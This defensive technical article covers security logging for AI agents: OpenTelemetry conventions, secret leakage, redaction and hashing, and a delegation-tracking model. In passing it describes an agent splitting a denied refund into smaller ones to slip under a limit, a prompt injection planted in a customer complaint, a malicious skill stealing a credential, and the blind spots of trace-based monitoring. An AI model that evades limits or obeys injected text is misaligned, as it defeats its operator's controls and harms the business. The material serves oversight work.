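# Security observability for AI agents: what to record about authority, policy and sandboxes, and how to keep secrets out of the record

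## What a security record of an AI agent must show, and why it can leak

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The actions reach the outside world through tools, which are functions that read a database, run a command, send a message or move money. An agent usually acts with authority that belongs to someone else, such as a company that lets it answer customers. When something goes wrong, that company needs to find out what the agent did and who allowed it.

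Security observability is the practice of collecting records that make this possible. The records are built from telemetry, which is the traces, events and measurements that a running system emits about itself. Engineers have long collected telemetry from web services, but agents add two difficulties. The same action can be proper or improper depending on whose authority the agent acted under. The text that passes through an agent also often contains passwords, customer data and private messages, which then end up in the record.

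### One refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer its customers. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for 40 euros back on order 8812. Under the shop's rules, refunds up to 25 euros go through automatically and larger ones need a person's approval.

The agent works in a loop, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes in the documentation of its toolkit for building agents. The model receives a prompt and requests one or more tool calls, the software runs them and returns the results, and the cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool. In the shop's case, the model first requests a lookup of order 8812. The software checks that the agent may read orders, runs the lookup and returns the order details (one lamp, 40 euros) with the customer's name and address. The model then requests a 40-euro refund. The software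 compares the amount with the 25-euro limit and holds the request until Maria, a supervisor, clicks "approve". The payment tool sends the money, the software returns the confirmation to the model, and the model writes a reply to the customer.

The *principal* is the person or service on whose behalf an agent acts. Here that is the shop's support department; the customer asked for the refund but has no power to issue it. The department gave the agent the right to read orders and issue refunds. This grant of authority is a *delegation*, and it may outlast any one run, since the agent can handle thousands of conversations under it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, uses "principal" more broadly, for every party whose authority or accountability bears on a tool call, from the human user to the tool itself.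 This broader usage is useful because a user may request something that the agent's operator prohibits, and a good record distinguishes the two.

The check on each requested action produces a *policy decision*: allow, deny or ask a person. The lookup got "allow" and the refund got "ask". Maria's click is an *approval*, a decision by a person or a saved rule that a proposed action may go ahead. The check can have several stages, and an entry that reads only "denied" does not show which one refused the action. In Anthropic's toolkit, custom code from the operator runs first, then rules that deny, then rules that call for a person's decision. The later rules still apply when the custom code allows an action.

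The agent's tools may run in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses the agent can reach. If the agent tried to contact an address outside the permitted list, the sandbox would refuse the connection, which is called a *sandbox denial*. The payment service also requires a secret key. Anthropic recommends keeping such keys outside the agent's environment. The agent sends its request without a key, and a proxy (a program that relays network traffic) adds the key before forwarding the request. This is called *credential injection*. Because the agent never holds the key, the key can enter its prompts only if the payment service includes it in a response.

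*Payload* means the content of prompts, tool arguments, tool results and messages, as opposed to facts about them. For example, the text of the customer's complaint is payload, but its length (300 characters) and the time the model received it (14:02) are not.

The structure for this record comes from tracing. A *trace* is the record of one run, a *span* is one timed operation in it, and an *event* is a single occurrence with a timestamp. *Traces*, an introductory page from the open telemetry standard OpenTelemetry, explains that every span carries the identifier of its trace and, except for the outermost span, the identifier of its parent. The outermost span of the refund run covers the whole conversation. Under it are spans for each model call, the lookup, the wait for Maria and the payment. Maria's click is an event because it happens at a single moment. If she approves only the next morning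 and a separate run pays out the money, a span link can connect the two traces.

The trace needs to record refused actions as well as completed ones. When the software denies a call, the model receives a rejection message as the tool's result and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it cannot proceed. An agent denied a refund of 40 euros might request two refunds of 20 euros, each under the limit. A log of completed payments would show two ordinary refunds, and a reader would need the earlier refusal to see that the agent had worked around the limit. Surapani and colleagues count limits on such accumulated actions among the main unsolved problems in authorizing agents.

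### What the agent did, under what authority, and why

Someone reading the record a month later may want to know what the agent did, what authority it acted under, or why the model chose the action. Each question requires different evidence.

A few facts are usually enough to establish what the agent did: the action (a refund), the target (order 8812), the amount (40 euros), the time (14:07) and the outcome (succeeded). The outcome is easy to neglect. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) examined 45 real sessions of coding agents and found that 40 of the 3,548 file changes the agents requested (1.1%) never took effect. A log written when each change was requested would show all 40 as done.

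Facts and payload overlap here. The order number and the amount are tool arguments, so they are strictly payload, but a record without any arguments would show only that some refund took place. The practical answer is to copy the few values that matter into named fields and leave out the rest, such as a free-text note that the model attaches to the refund.

Facts can also establish authority. These include the principal, the delegation, the rule and its version, the policy decision, and the approver. None of them requires the customer's message, but they are often missing. The payment service may log a valid key belonging to "support-agent" but nothing that leads back to Maria or the 25-euro rule. Surapani and colleagues call this the attribution gap. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organizations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor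 across all their environments. They qualify the figure with "if representative", which seems right for an industry survey.

Even a full set of such facts cannot prove what a person intended. A login or a signature can prove that Maria's account approved 40 euros, but not that she read the complaint or meant to approve this refund rather than just clicking through a queue. Surapani and colleagues distinguish proof that the holder of a key signed something from proof that a human intended the specific effect, and they regard proof of intent as an open problem that more cryptography will not solve.

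The model's reason for choosing the refund is even harder to establish. It may have applied the shop's returns policy correctly, misread the order, or obeyed a sentence that the customer slipped into the complaint telling it to pay. The last case is *prompt injection*, in which the agent treats text it was only supposed to process as an instruction. The facts about the action look the same in all three cases, so telling them apart usually requires the payload, in particular the text the model had available when it chose. That text can differ from the full conversation, because Anthropic's software replaces older messages with a summary when the model's context (the text it can take into account at one time) nears its limit, and early instructions may drop out. Even with the right text, an investigator can only infer why the model chose the refund.

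Some questions that seem to need payload can be answered without it. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built data workflows with synthetic customers and deliberate faults, then gave a repair program different versions of each trace. One workflow should have returned 64 records of customer A but returned 16 of customer B. In one version of its trace, redaction, the removal or replacement of sensitive values, had blanked both identities, so the program could not compare them and changed nothing. Another version recorded that no row belonged to the requested customer, which Xu and colleagues call a comparison fact. With that, the program fixed the fault without learning who A was. The program detected all 60 faults that mixed up customers when it had comparison facts, and none after pattern-based redaction.

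The shop could do the same, with a field stating that order 8812 belongs to the person who wrote in. But someone has to foresee the need for that comparison. Xu and colleagues tried a second, independently written repair program, which handled all 42 faults using traces with consistent pseudonyms but only 39 using comparison facts. Two of the three failures came from a file setting that the export had left out.

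### Why agent records leak more readily than service logs

A conventional web service logs fields that a programmer chose, such as a status code, a duration or a user number. An agent's inputs and outputs are free text, and nobody can predict everything a customer will type. A customer who wants a refund may well paste in a card number. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* warn that recorded output messages are likely to contain sensitive information, including personal data.

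Prompts, tool arguments and tool results accumulate in the model's context over a session, so a trace that captures the full input of every model call will repeat the card number in each call after the customer typed it. In the coding sessions that Khan and Kumar K S studied, strings that looked like credentials appeared in 1,326 of 102,233 raw records, spread over 16 of the 45 sessions. The 208 matches that they rated as high-confidence came from only five distinct tokens.

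Many secrets reach an agent's transcript without anyone typing them into a prompt, because they are in configuration files the agent reads or command lines it prints. *SlotGuard* (2026) reports a case in which a debugging command listed the running processes, including a command line that contained a key for a cloud AI service. The listing went into the transcript bound for the model's provider. The key was embedded in shell syntax, where a scanner for standard key formats can easily miss it.

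Printed output is especially hazardous in agents because their frameworks feed it back into the model's context, whereas in ordinary software a careless debug message stays on a console or in a log file. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17,022 skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and scripts for agents. It found credential leaks in 520 of them (3.1%) and attributed 73.5% of the vulnerability issues to debug printing. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) analysed code in a different registry for the same flaw. It confirmed 22 leaking skills, and a sample suggested about 125 more. Code analysis misses secrets that appear only at run time, so the true number is probably higher, but most skills do not leak in this way.

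Reading the agent's answers will not reveal these leaks. *AgentLeak* (2026) tested five models on 100 scenarios each, and in over 65% of scenarios sensitive data reached tool inputs or logs but not the reply to the user. Its scenarios were designed to provoke leaks, so the percentage does not apply to everyday use. Even so, the shop's traces could fill up with card numbers while its replies to customers contained none.

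The recorded data can exist in many copies. The shop's trace may pass through a collector, a program that receives telemetry, sometimes alters it, and forwards it to storage. It may then go to a tracing vendor and to a SIEM, the system in which a security team gathers and searches events from many sources. The model's provider also receives the prompts, and Anthropic's toolkit writes session transcripts to local disk even when the operator mirrors them elsewhere. Each copy has its own readers and its own deletion date. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends redaction before storage because once personal data is in a log, every later access to that log is a data protection concern.

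Redaction by pattern can leave identifying data in the record. In the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, it removed plain e-mail addresses but left encoded ones in notifications, and a matching program still identified the requested customer in 225 of 240 executions. The same program identified nobody from comparison facts. Numbers alone can also identify people. An attacker who already knew how many rows each customer had could identify the right customer in 97 of 240 executions under each of the 15 export methods, until Xu and colleagues removed certain counters. Similarly, anyone who had seen a customer's bank statement could match that customer to a record of a 40-euro refund at 14:07 on a given Tuesday.

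### Debugging traces and security records

The same software often produces traces for developers and records for security teams, but the two groups need different information. A commentary on OpenTelemetry's conventions, TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader*, contrasts a developer, who needs to know which build of the agent ran, with an auditor, who needs to know who authorized it, under what constraints, and whether the constraints held. Existing tools are divided in a similar way. According to *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026), debugging platforms typically cover a single application and often let users inspect prompts, while enterprise audit logs cover many tools but record separate events, without representing authority that lasts from one event to the next. For the refund, a debugging platform might hold the conversation and an audit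 log the payment, but neither would link the payment to the department's grant.

AWS suggests keeping debug logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days, and compliance logs for one to seven years depending on the regulations that apply.

A security record must also be complete. Tracing systems often keep only a sample of traces, and a developer looking for the cause of slow lookups can work from one in a hundred. OpenTelemetry's conventions list the attributes that software should set early so that it can decide which traces to keep. But if the entry for Maria's approval is missing from a security record, an investigator cannot tell whether the entry was lost or nobody approved the refund. AWS lists logging only errors as a common mistake, since investigators also need the successful operations to reconstruct the sequence of events. It also recommends storage that prevents later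 alteration.

A single stream with a single retention period therefore serves both purposes badly. Two weeks is too short if the customer disputes the refund three months later, and seven years is too long to keep the complaint, which contains a card number.

Researchers disagree about how much payload belongs in the security record. Surapani and colleagues want it to include the task or prompt behind each action, the tool inputs with sensitive fields redacted, and the tool outputs, though they concede that such a complete log becomes a high-value target. Khan and Kumar K S built a prototype that keeps no content. Its record takes up a fifth of the space of the raw transcripts and contained no credential matches, but a reader could not use it to work out why a model acted as it did. As a compromise, the shop might keep the facts of the refund for years and the payload for a few weeks in a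 separate store with tighter access. Once the payload was deleted, the record would still show that Maria approved 40 euros on order 8812, but nobody could check whether a planted sentence in the complaint had led the model to propose the refund.

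## OpenTelemetry: a common format for agent traces, with content left out by default

OpenTelemetry gives software from different makers a common way to send traces. Its generative-AI conventions add a shared vocabulary for agents, so that a tool's name, for example, always appears under `gen_ai.tool.name`. The vocabulary is needed because two teams can both emit valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what a model call means, as Wang (2026) notes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*. If the shop's support agent and stock agent each used its own name for that field, a search for every refund would have to include both names.

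The vocabulary is unfinished. According to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), a working group started on it in April 2024, and every release of OpenTelemetry's conventions from version 1.37 to 1.41 changed the generative-AI part. In June 2026 the project moved that part to a separate repository so that it could change on its own schedule. A notice, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, replaces the old page, which the project no longer maintains. Wang found that, as of 21 August 2026, the new repository still marked the conventions as "Development" and had no official release. The repository's front page has "TODO" where OpenTelemetry would normally give the schema address, which software uses to identify the version of the names a record follows.

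Investigators need to know which version of the conventions a record follows, because attribute names change. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and software built for version 1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep emitting the old names until its operator opts in to the new ones. A company with agents of different ages may therefore store the same fact under two names, and a search for the newer name will miss the older agents' records without warning. Until the project publishes releases, it would help to store the version of the conventions in each record.

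### Spans for the agent, the model and the tool

Most of an agent's trace consists of `invoke_agent` spans, which cover a task given to an agent, `chat` spans, which cover a call to a model, and `execute_tool` spans, which cover one run of a tool. The refund of 40 euros would look roughly like this:

```
invoke_agent shop-support
├── chat (model)
├── execute_tool lookup_order
├── chat (model)
├── execute_tool issue_refund
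└── chat (model)
```

The parent identifiers on the five lower spans let a program rebuild the tree even when the spans arrive out of order. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the top span should give the agent's name, identifier and version where available, along with a conversation identifier. A `chat` span must name the operation and the provider. It usually also gives the model requested, the model that answered, the number of input and output tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), and the reason the model stopped. An `execute_tool` span gives the tool's name and type and a call identifier. If any of these operations fails, its span also carries an `error.type`.

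OpenTelemetry cautions that the recorded provider name may be wrong. Many services imitate OpenAI's interface, and software built for that interface may record "openai" when another company runs the model. If the shop had to establish who received a customer's card number, the server address on the span would be a useful check.

The tree also doesn't record which model call requested the refund. The second `chat` span and the refund sit side by side under the same parent. The stop reason on the `chat` span can show that the model asked for a tool, but not which call it made. The call identifier would show that, but on the model's side it appears inside the output messages, which the software does not record by default. When the model makes one tool call at a time, the order of the spans is a good enough guide. When it requests several calls to the same tool at once, a reader may be unable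 to tell them apart.

Tools often run on a separate server, which the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools. According to Greptime, the agent and the server used to produce separate traces, with nothing to join them. Under the MCP conventions, which arrived in version 1.39, the agent's side sends the identifiers of its trace and current span with the request, and the server starts its own span as a child of the agent's span. Both sides have to support this. If the agent's framework already records an `execute_tool` span, the MCP software should add its details to that span, because a second one would make a single refund look like two. The link between spans shows which operation called which, but not whether the caller had the authority to do so. The delegation model from Splunk and Cisco addresses that gap.

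Spans appear only where someone has added code to emit them. Application code often runs tools directly, so OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans by hand for calls that automatic recording does not cover. If the shop's developers forgot to do this for the payment tool, the trace would show no refund even if the agent had issued one.

### A credential that left before the model call

Some of an agent's activity falls outside all of these spans. Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) reports a controlled test with a coding agent and a malicious skill that the researchers had found in circulation. They added a step that ran while the agent's software was still preparing the skill's text for the model. The model refused to run the skill when it received the text, but a credential had already left the machine during the added step.

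In this test, a trace of the model's input and output would have contained only a suspicious skill and a refusal, so a reader would probably have concluded that the attack had failed. Levine, Lejeail and Mooney argue in *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents* that such traces capture only two events in a longer path. They work for Datadog, which sells monitoring for the rest of that path, but the order of events in the test supports their argument. Because they built the test themselves, it shows that the blind spot exists but not how often attackers use it.

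Two other records, of the processes started on the machine and of its outgoing connections, could have revealed the theft. The operating system or a sandbox can supply both. The conventions have no operation for preparing a prompt, so a developer who wanted that step in the trace would have to define a custom span. Levine and colleagues add that a project's configuration files can cause coding agents to run code before the developer has typed anything. A security record that begins with the first prompt can therefore miss the execution of that code.

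### Which content is opt-in, and where it can go

The conventions make payload opt-in, which means that software should leave it out unless the operator turns it on. The main opt-in fields are:

- the system instructions, which the operator gives the model separately from the conversation
- the input and output messages
- the definitions of the tools available to the model
- the arguments and the result of each tool call

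For retrieval, the search query and the documents found are also opt-in. OpenTelemetry gives sensitivity and size as the reasons, but mainly size for tool definitions. System prompts made up 69% of all input tokens in the traces that Datadog analysed for a 2026 report, according to Levine and colleagues. A company that captures the full input of every call would therefore fill much of its storage with repeated copies of its own instructions. It could instead store each version of the instructions once and record only the version number in the trace.

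With content off, the refund trace shows that `issue_refund` ran at 14:07 without an error. It omits the amount and the order number because both are arguments. The shop can leave the arguments field off and still record these two values in custom fields.

The default protects only the fields it covers, so a developer can still put a customer's message into a custom field. `error.type` is meant for a short error class such as "timeout", but a developer who writes the whole error message there may also record part of the request that caused the error.

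An operator who wants content can record it directly on the spans. OpenTelemetry considers this suitable where the volume is manageable and either no privacy rules apply or the trace store complies with them, for example in testing before release. Everyone who can open the trace can then read the messages, and long conversations may exceed the storage system's size limits.

For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, the recommended pattern is to store the content elsewhere and put a reference to it on the span. The content can then have its own access rules and be deleted earlier than the facts of the refund. Greptime claims that most production teams end up doing this, but gives no figures. The conventions also define an event that records a model call's content separately from the trace. That event is opt-in too, and according to Wang, some programming languages do not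 yet support it.

To store content separately, the operator supplies a hook, a function that the recording software calls with the instructions, inputs and outputs of each model call. The software should call it even when sampling discards the span. If the shop kept one trace in a hundred and its hook uploaded everything, it would store the text of every conversation but have no spans pointing to that text for 99 in a hundred. Anyone asked to delete a customer's data would have to search the content store directly.

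OpenTelemetry has not yet settled how to write the reference, and that passage is another "TODO". One vendor's viewer may therefore be unable to follow references written by another vendor's software. An expired reference also looks the same as a reference to text that someone removed on purpose. The shop can tell them apart by recording the planned deletion date next to the reference.

### Redaction in the application, the collector and storage

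An operator who records content can still redact it before anyone reads it. How well this protects the content depends on where the redaction happens, because redaction does not change copies that already exist.

The earliest point is inside the application. The hook is allowed to change the messages it receives, and software that also writes content to spans should do so only after the hook has run, so that the spans get the altered version. The raw text then never enters the telemetry, but it has already reached the model's provider, because the hook runs after the model responds. It may also remain in a session transcript on disk or in the program's printed output. Each application also needs its own rules, so card numbers can get through if one team leaves out a rule.

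A collector can apply one set of rules to the telemetry of many applications, which makes the rules easier to maintain and check. By the time the collector applies them, the raw text has left the application and crossed a network. If the connection to the collector failed earlier, the text may also be waiting on disk in a queue. An application that sends its traces straight to a vendor bypasses the collector's rules.

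Redaction in storage comes last, when the text may already be in backups, search indexes and sent alerts, and people may have read it in the trace. Some systems mask values only on the screen, so administrators and anyone who steals the database can still read the original. Late redaction is still useful when a team discovers a kind of secret that its earlier rules did not cover, but if that secret is a working credential, the team also has to revoke it.

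A sensible arrangement for the refund agent would be to select the permitted fields in the application and use the collector to catch mistakes. Selecting fields is safer than searching free text for patterns because scanners miss some secrets, as two studies of leaked agent records show.

Redacting a record is also simpler than redacting live traffic. Levine and colleagues point out that an agent may need to pass a credential to an authorized tool, though the same credential should not appear in its reply to a user. A rule for live messages therefore has to take into account where each message is going. No tool depends on the trace, so a rule for telemetry can remove the credential from every record.

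### Deleting, masking and hashing

A rule that finds a sensitive value, such as a ten-digit customer number, can delete the value, mask part of it, or replace it with a hash.

Deletion is the safest option, but it leaves an investigator nothing to compare. If five refunds went out in one night, the investigator could not tell whether they went to five customers or one.

Masking usually keeps the last few digits, which lets a support worker confirm a number that a customer reads out over the phone. Those digits can also help identify the customer. Among 50,000 customers with evenly spread numbers, about five share the same last four digits, and the time of the conversation may be enough to pick out one of them. These shared endings also produce false matches.

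A hash function turns any input into a string of fixed length that looks random. The same input always gives the same string, so a reader can see that two refunds went to one customer without seeing the number. Nobody can practically run the function backwards, which is why many developers regard hashed values as safe. An attacker can instead hash every possible customer number and look for a match. Ten digits allow 10^10 values. At an assumed speed of a billion hashes a second, the calculation is

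10^10 ÷ 10^9 = 10 seconds

for all of them, and about five seconds on average to find one. The attacker can also save the results. At 32 bytes per hash the full list takes up 320 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk, and it then reveals every customer number in the record by lookup. A four-digit order number such as 8812 has only 10,000 possible values, which at the same speed takes a hundred-thousandth of a second.

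Plain hashing is especially weak when a masked copy of the same value is also recorded. Suppose one system records a 16-digit card number with the first six and last four digits visible, and another stores a plain hash of the same number. The mask hides six digits, but only 100,000 combinations are valid because one digit of a card number is a checksum. Someone with both records could hash each possible card number until one matched, which would reveal the full number more easily than either record alone.

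These attacks work because there are few possible inputs, so a longer hash does not make them harder. A randomly generated 128-bit access token has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 10^22 years. A team could keep a plain hash of such a token to check later whether a leaked token had passed through its agent, but a plain hash would not protect a password that a person chose.

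Keyed hashing adds a secret key to the calculation. Someone who steals only the record can no longer test guesses, because each test requires the key, and a 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, too many to try. The investigator can still match entries, since the same customer number and key always give the same result. This is one way to produce the consistent pseudonyms that Xu and colleagues tested.

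An attacker who obtains both the key and the record can undo this protection in ten seconds, so the key belongs with the application or the collector, away from the stored traces. Because a customer's pseudonym stays the same, someone who knows that the customer complains every Monday can recognize the pattern. Changing the key each month limits such patterns, but then an investigator cannot match a refund in May to one in June unless someone has kept the old keys.

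A keyed hash also does not protect against an insider who can use the system to compute one. An employee who opens a conversation as a known customer and then looks at the trace learns that customer's pseudonym without seeing the key. For the shop, a keyed hash of the customer number is still the best choice where investigators need to connect entries. Deletion is better for card numbers, which investigators have no reason to compare.

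### Authority, policy, sandbox and approval events

Content settings determine how much the trace exposes. The trace needs other fields to establish authority, and the OpenTelemetry conventions define few of them.

| Subject | What the conventions define | What they do not define |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Agent name, identifier and version; conversation identifier | The principal, the delegation, whose credential the agent used |
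| Policy | A general error class for a failed operation | The decision (allow, deny or ask), the rule and its version |
| Sandbox | The same general error class | An event for a blocked file, process or network address |
| Approval | Nothing specific | Who approved, when, and which action the approval covered |

Kovrr, a vendor of risk-management software, observes that a span does not show whether the person behind the agent was authorized to see the data, or whether the agent used its own credential or a delegated one. TinyFish also finds no place in the format for approval evidence or records of policy enforcement. In the refund trace, Maria's decision would appear only as a gap between two spans, which a slow network could also cause.

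Refused actions are even easier to leave out of a trace. If the software denies a refund before the tool runs, the trace may contain no `execute_tool` span for it, because there was no execution to record. A contributor to the project, slovingu8688-beep, has proposed an event for actions that the software evaluated and deliberately did not carry out.

The conventions include an event for evaluation results, which can hold a score such as 0.85 for relevance, but they do not define what counts as compliance with a policy. Kovrr defends leaving this out because a standard verdict would require a standard policy, and organizations have different policies. That is a good reason not to standardize the rules, but a weaker reason not to standardize how verdicts are recorded, since two companies with entirely different rules can both record "denied by rule 7".

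*OTEP*, a May 2026 proposal by eeee2345, took that approach. It suggested fields for the rule that matched, the set of rules it came from, a severity, and the resulting action (allow, block, warn or ask). An optional identifier would connect the entry to related records. The contributor closed the proposal the same day because a project member explained that it belonged in the new repository. The fields would suit the shop's 25-euro rule fairly well, with "ask" as the action. But they were designed for detecting threats, and the shop would have to assign a severity to an ordinary refund. The proposal also has no field for Maria's name or her answer, and refers to a separate discussion about approving tool calls.

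A group working on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, has a narrower design. Kube Agentic Networking's *0033 Observability* proposes a child span that records which one rule decided the outcome and whether it allowed or denied the request. Spans for rules that did not affect the decision would be optional. The group offers its fields for possible inclusion in OpenTelemetry's conventions.

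For now the shop has to define its own fields, such as `shop.policy.decision` and `shop.approval.by`. Any OpenTelemetry collector can carry them, but another company's security tool can't interpret them until someone writes a translation.

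## A delegation model from Splunk and Cisco: which actions belonged to which grant of authority

A field such as `shop.approval.by` can record that Maria approved a refund. But an agent may work under several grants of authority at once, and neither that field nor the trace shows which grant each action belonged to. In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, Mishra and Sharad, of the log-analysis company Splunk and its owner Cisco, prove that ordinary telemetry cannot determine this in general, and they propose a record that can.

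### Six events with two possible histories

Suppose the shop's support department gives its agent two jobs on the same afternoon. Under grant A the agent answers customers and may look up their contact details. Under grant B it writes a report on broken lamps for the supplier, and may read orders but not contact details. The agent uses one account for both jobs, and its trace contains six tool calls under the same parent span:

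| Event | Recorded action | History 1 | History 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read order 8812 | A | A |
| 2 | Read order 8790 | B | B |
| 3 | Read a customer's contact details | A | B |
| 4 | Write the lamp report | B | B |
| 5 | Send a reply to the customer | A | A |
| 6 | Share the lamp report with the supplier | B | B |

In history 1 the agent stayed within both grants. In history 2 it looked up contact details for the report, although grant B did not allow that lookup, and may have passed them to the supplier. Both histories have the same actions, times and parent links, so the trace cannot show which one happened.

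Mishra and Sharad prove this for any set of two or more events. In their notation, E is the set of events, R_causal the links between them (such as a span's parent), and attr their attributes (actor, action, resource, outcome, time). D is the set of delegations, and R_auth states which event ran under which delegation. Ordinary telemetry keeps only the first three:

F(E, R_causal, attr, D, R_auth) = (E, R_causal, attr)

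F gives the same output for every way of dividing the events between two delegations, so nobody can work out the right division from the output. This is what it means for the delegation to be *non-identifiable*. With six events and two delegations that each covered at least one of them, there are 2^6 − 2 = 62 possible divisions.

The proof is short because its conclusion, that a record without a delegation field does not determine the delegation, is close to its assumption. It is still useful to security teams that might otherwise expect cleverer analysis of existing logs to be enough. An investigator can sometimes infer the grant from a real log. If only grant B allowed sharing with suppliers, and the agent kept to its grants, event 6 must belong to B. The proof also assumes that no attribute reveals the delegation. If the shop issued a separate credential for each grant and logged which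 one each call used, an investigator could match all six events to their grants.

### Why a session identifier does not repair the record

If the agent does both jobs in one session, all six events carry the same session identifier. One grant can also cover many sessions, such as when the agent retries a failed step, starts a second agent, or pays out a refund the next morning. OpenTelemetry's span links can connect the refund's two traces, but they show only that the operations are related, not that they share a grant. A task identifier doesn't show a shared grant either once the agent hands part of the work to another agent that has its own task identifier.

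The principal's name does not show which grant an action belonged to either. Kube Agentic Networking proposes using W3C Baggage, a standard way of attaching named values to a request as it moves between services, to pass along the identifier of the user who delegated authority. Both of the shop's grants came from the same department, so all six events would carry the same value. Baggage could also carry a delegation identifier, but Mishra and Sharad regard a free-text label as insufficient. Software might reuse the label for a different grant, or a compromised agent might attach a harmless grant's label to its actions.

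Without a reliable identifier, investigators have to guess which actions belong together from their time, tool or trace. Mishra and Sharad give an example of five actions in a document editor and the chat service Slack, all by one user and one agent within a short time. These could plausibly be one piece of work if grouped by time, two if grouped by tool, or five if grouped by trace.

### Two graphs and four requirements

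The model treats execution and authority as separate graphs. In the *execution graph*, a link means that one operation led to another, as with a span and its parent. In the *authority graph*, a link connects a delegation to an action that ran under it, or to a narrower delegation derived from it. The shop's six events are connected in the execution graph but belong to two delegations. A refund approved in the evening and paid in the morning may form two separate pieces of the execution graph under one delegation.

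To keep both graphs intact, a record has to meet four requirements:

- A delegation identifier always refers to the same grant.
- The record keeps the delegation identifier separate from the trace identifier, so that either can span several of the other.
- When an agent passes authority on, the new delegation refers to its parent.
- Different tools describe the same kind of action in the same terms.

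Mishra and Sharad add a fifth for records that may serve as evidence: a trusted component has to tie the delegation identifier to an authenticated principal.

With such a record, an investigator can find everything done under grant B, including the work of any agents that received part of it. The links between delegations also help detect someone who splits an improper job into small pieces. An insider might issue ten delegations that each read one sensitive document and an eleventh that shares the results. Each delegation looks modest, but all eleven trace back to the same principal. The sudden rise in short-lived delegations is also a warning sign.

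### A gateway that labels each tool call

Mishra and Sharad place the trusted component in a gateway, which sits between the agent and its tools. For each call, the gateway:

1. reads the name of the tool, the operation, the resource and the outcome
2. attaches an authenticated principal and a delegation identifier that it has issued or checked
3. translates the tool's own name for the operation into a common verb
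4. sends the finished event to the log.

The four basic verbs are *read*, *write*, *share* and *invoke*. The gateway translates operations into verbs by fixed rules, so `download` becomes *read*, `commit` becomes *write* and `addMember` becomes *share*. *Invoke* covers operations that start something, such as running a job. The full vocabulary also has more specific verbs, such as *search*, *delete* and *revoke*.

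Optional labels add whether data left the organization, what kind of recipient received it, and how sensitive the resource was. The entry for event 6 might look like this:

```
time                        14:06:10
event_id                    e6
delegation_id               grant-B
principal.user_id           support-department
agent.agent_id              support-agent
tool.name                   files
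action.semantic             share
action.tier2.direction      external
resource.sensitivity_label  internal
```

The first seven fields are required. Trace identifiers are optional, because it must be possible to match an action to its grant even when tracing fails. If a call arrives without a delegation, the gateway logs it as "unbound" instead of inferring one.

The gateway still has to determine which grant a call belongs to, which it can do if each job has its own authenticated session. If the agent handled the customer and the lamp report in one conversation, the gateway would depend on the agent to say which job required the contact details. Mishra and Sharad treat such statements as untrusted hints, because a compromised agent could supply false ones. To reliably identify the grant behind event 3, a shop would therefore have to keep the two jobs in separate sessions from the start.

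The gateway also records only the calls that pass through it. If the shop's network blocks every other route to the tools, a missing entry is evidence that the agent didn't call the tool. Otherwise, an agent can call a tool directly without leaving a log entry, although someone may investigate if a tool on the shop's inventory has no entries.

### How existing methods performed on synthetic data

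Mishra and Sharad measured how well investigators could reconstruct delegations without the new identifier. They simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. Between 10% and 40% of users had overlapping delegations, and 60% to 80% of events carried trace identifiers. They ran three workflows 3,000 times each: parallel reads across several tools, cooperation between agents, and trial and error.

Mishra and Sharad compared three ways of grouping events. The first used traces, or session or task identifiers where traces were missing. The second grouped events by time, using windows of 5 seconds, 30 seconds or 2 minutes, and the reported results are for whichever window worked best. The third was a hybrid that combined traces, sessions and time with the user, agent and tool, which they consider close to current practice in SIEM systems.

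The table gives the share of a delegation's events that each method recovered, shown as the median across delegations with the fifth percentile in brackets.

| Workflow | Disconnected pieces per delegation (median) | Traces only | Time window | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reads | 35 | 6% (3%) | 100% (79%) | 100% (100%) |
| Cooperating agents | 1 | 100% (50%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
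| Trial and error | 55 | 4% (3%) | 100% (68%) | 100% (100%) |

Grouping by trace fails badly when one delegation is scattered over dozens of disconnected pieces. The hybrid's perfect scores on this problem may mean little, because none of the reported measures counts the events that a method wrongly adds. A method that put every event in the log into a single group would also recover 100% of each delegation. The hybrid also left a median of 1,543 possible groupings for the parallel reads and 107,718 for the cooperating agents.

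The commentary on these results contradicts the table in two places. It attributes a median of 10,856 possible groupings among cooperating agents to the trace-only method, while the table lists that number under time windows. It also attributes the 79% to the hybrid, which the table does not. The table is probably right about the cooperating agents, because each delegation in that workflow formed a single connected trace. The experiment therefore did not reproduce the scattered multi-agent traces that Mishra and Sharad give as a main reason for their model. They describe the match between delegations and traces as a coincidence of the setup.

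The new record scores perfectly in every workflow, but Mishra and Sharad acknowledge that the experiment's design guarantees this. They recorded the correct answers at the gateway, where the delegation identifier also originates. The perfect score applies only to calls that went through the gateway, about 80% in the simulation. The experiment therefore tests the older methods under assumed conditions, but provides little evidence of how reliably a company could assign the identifiers in practice.

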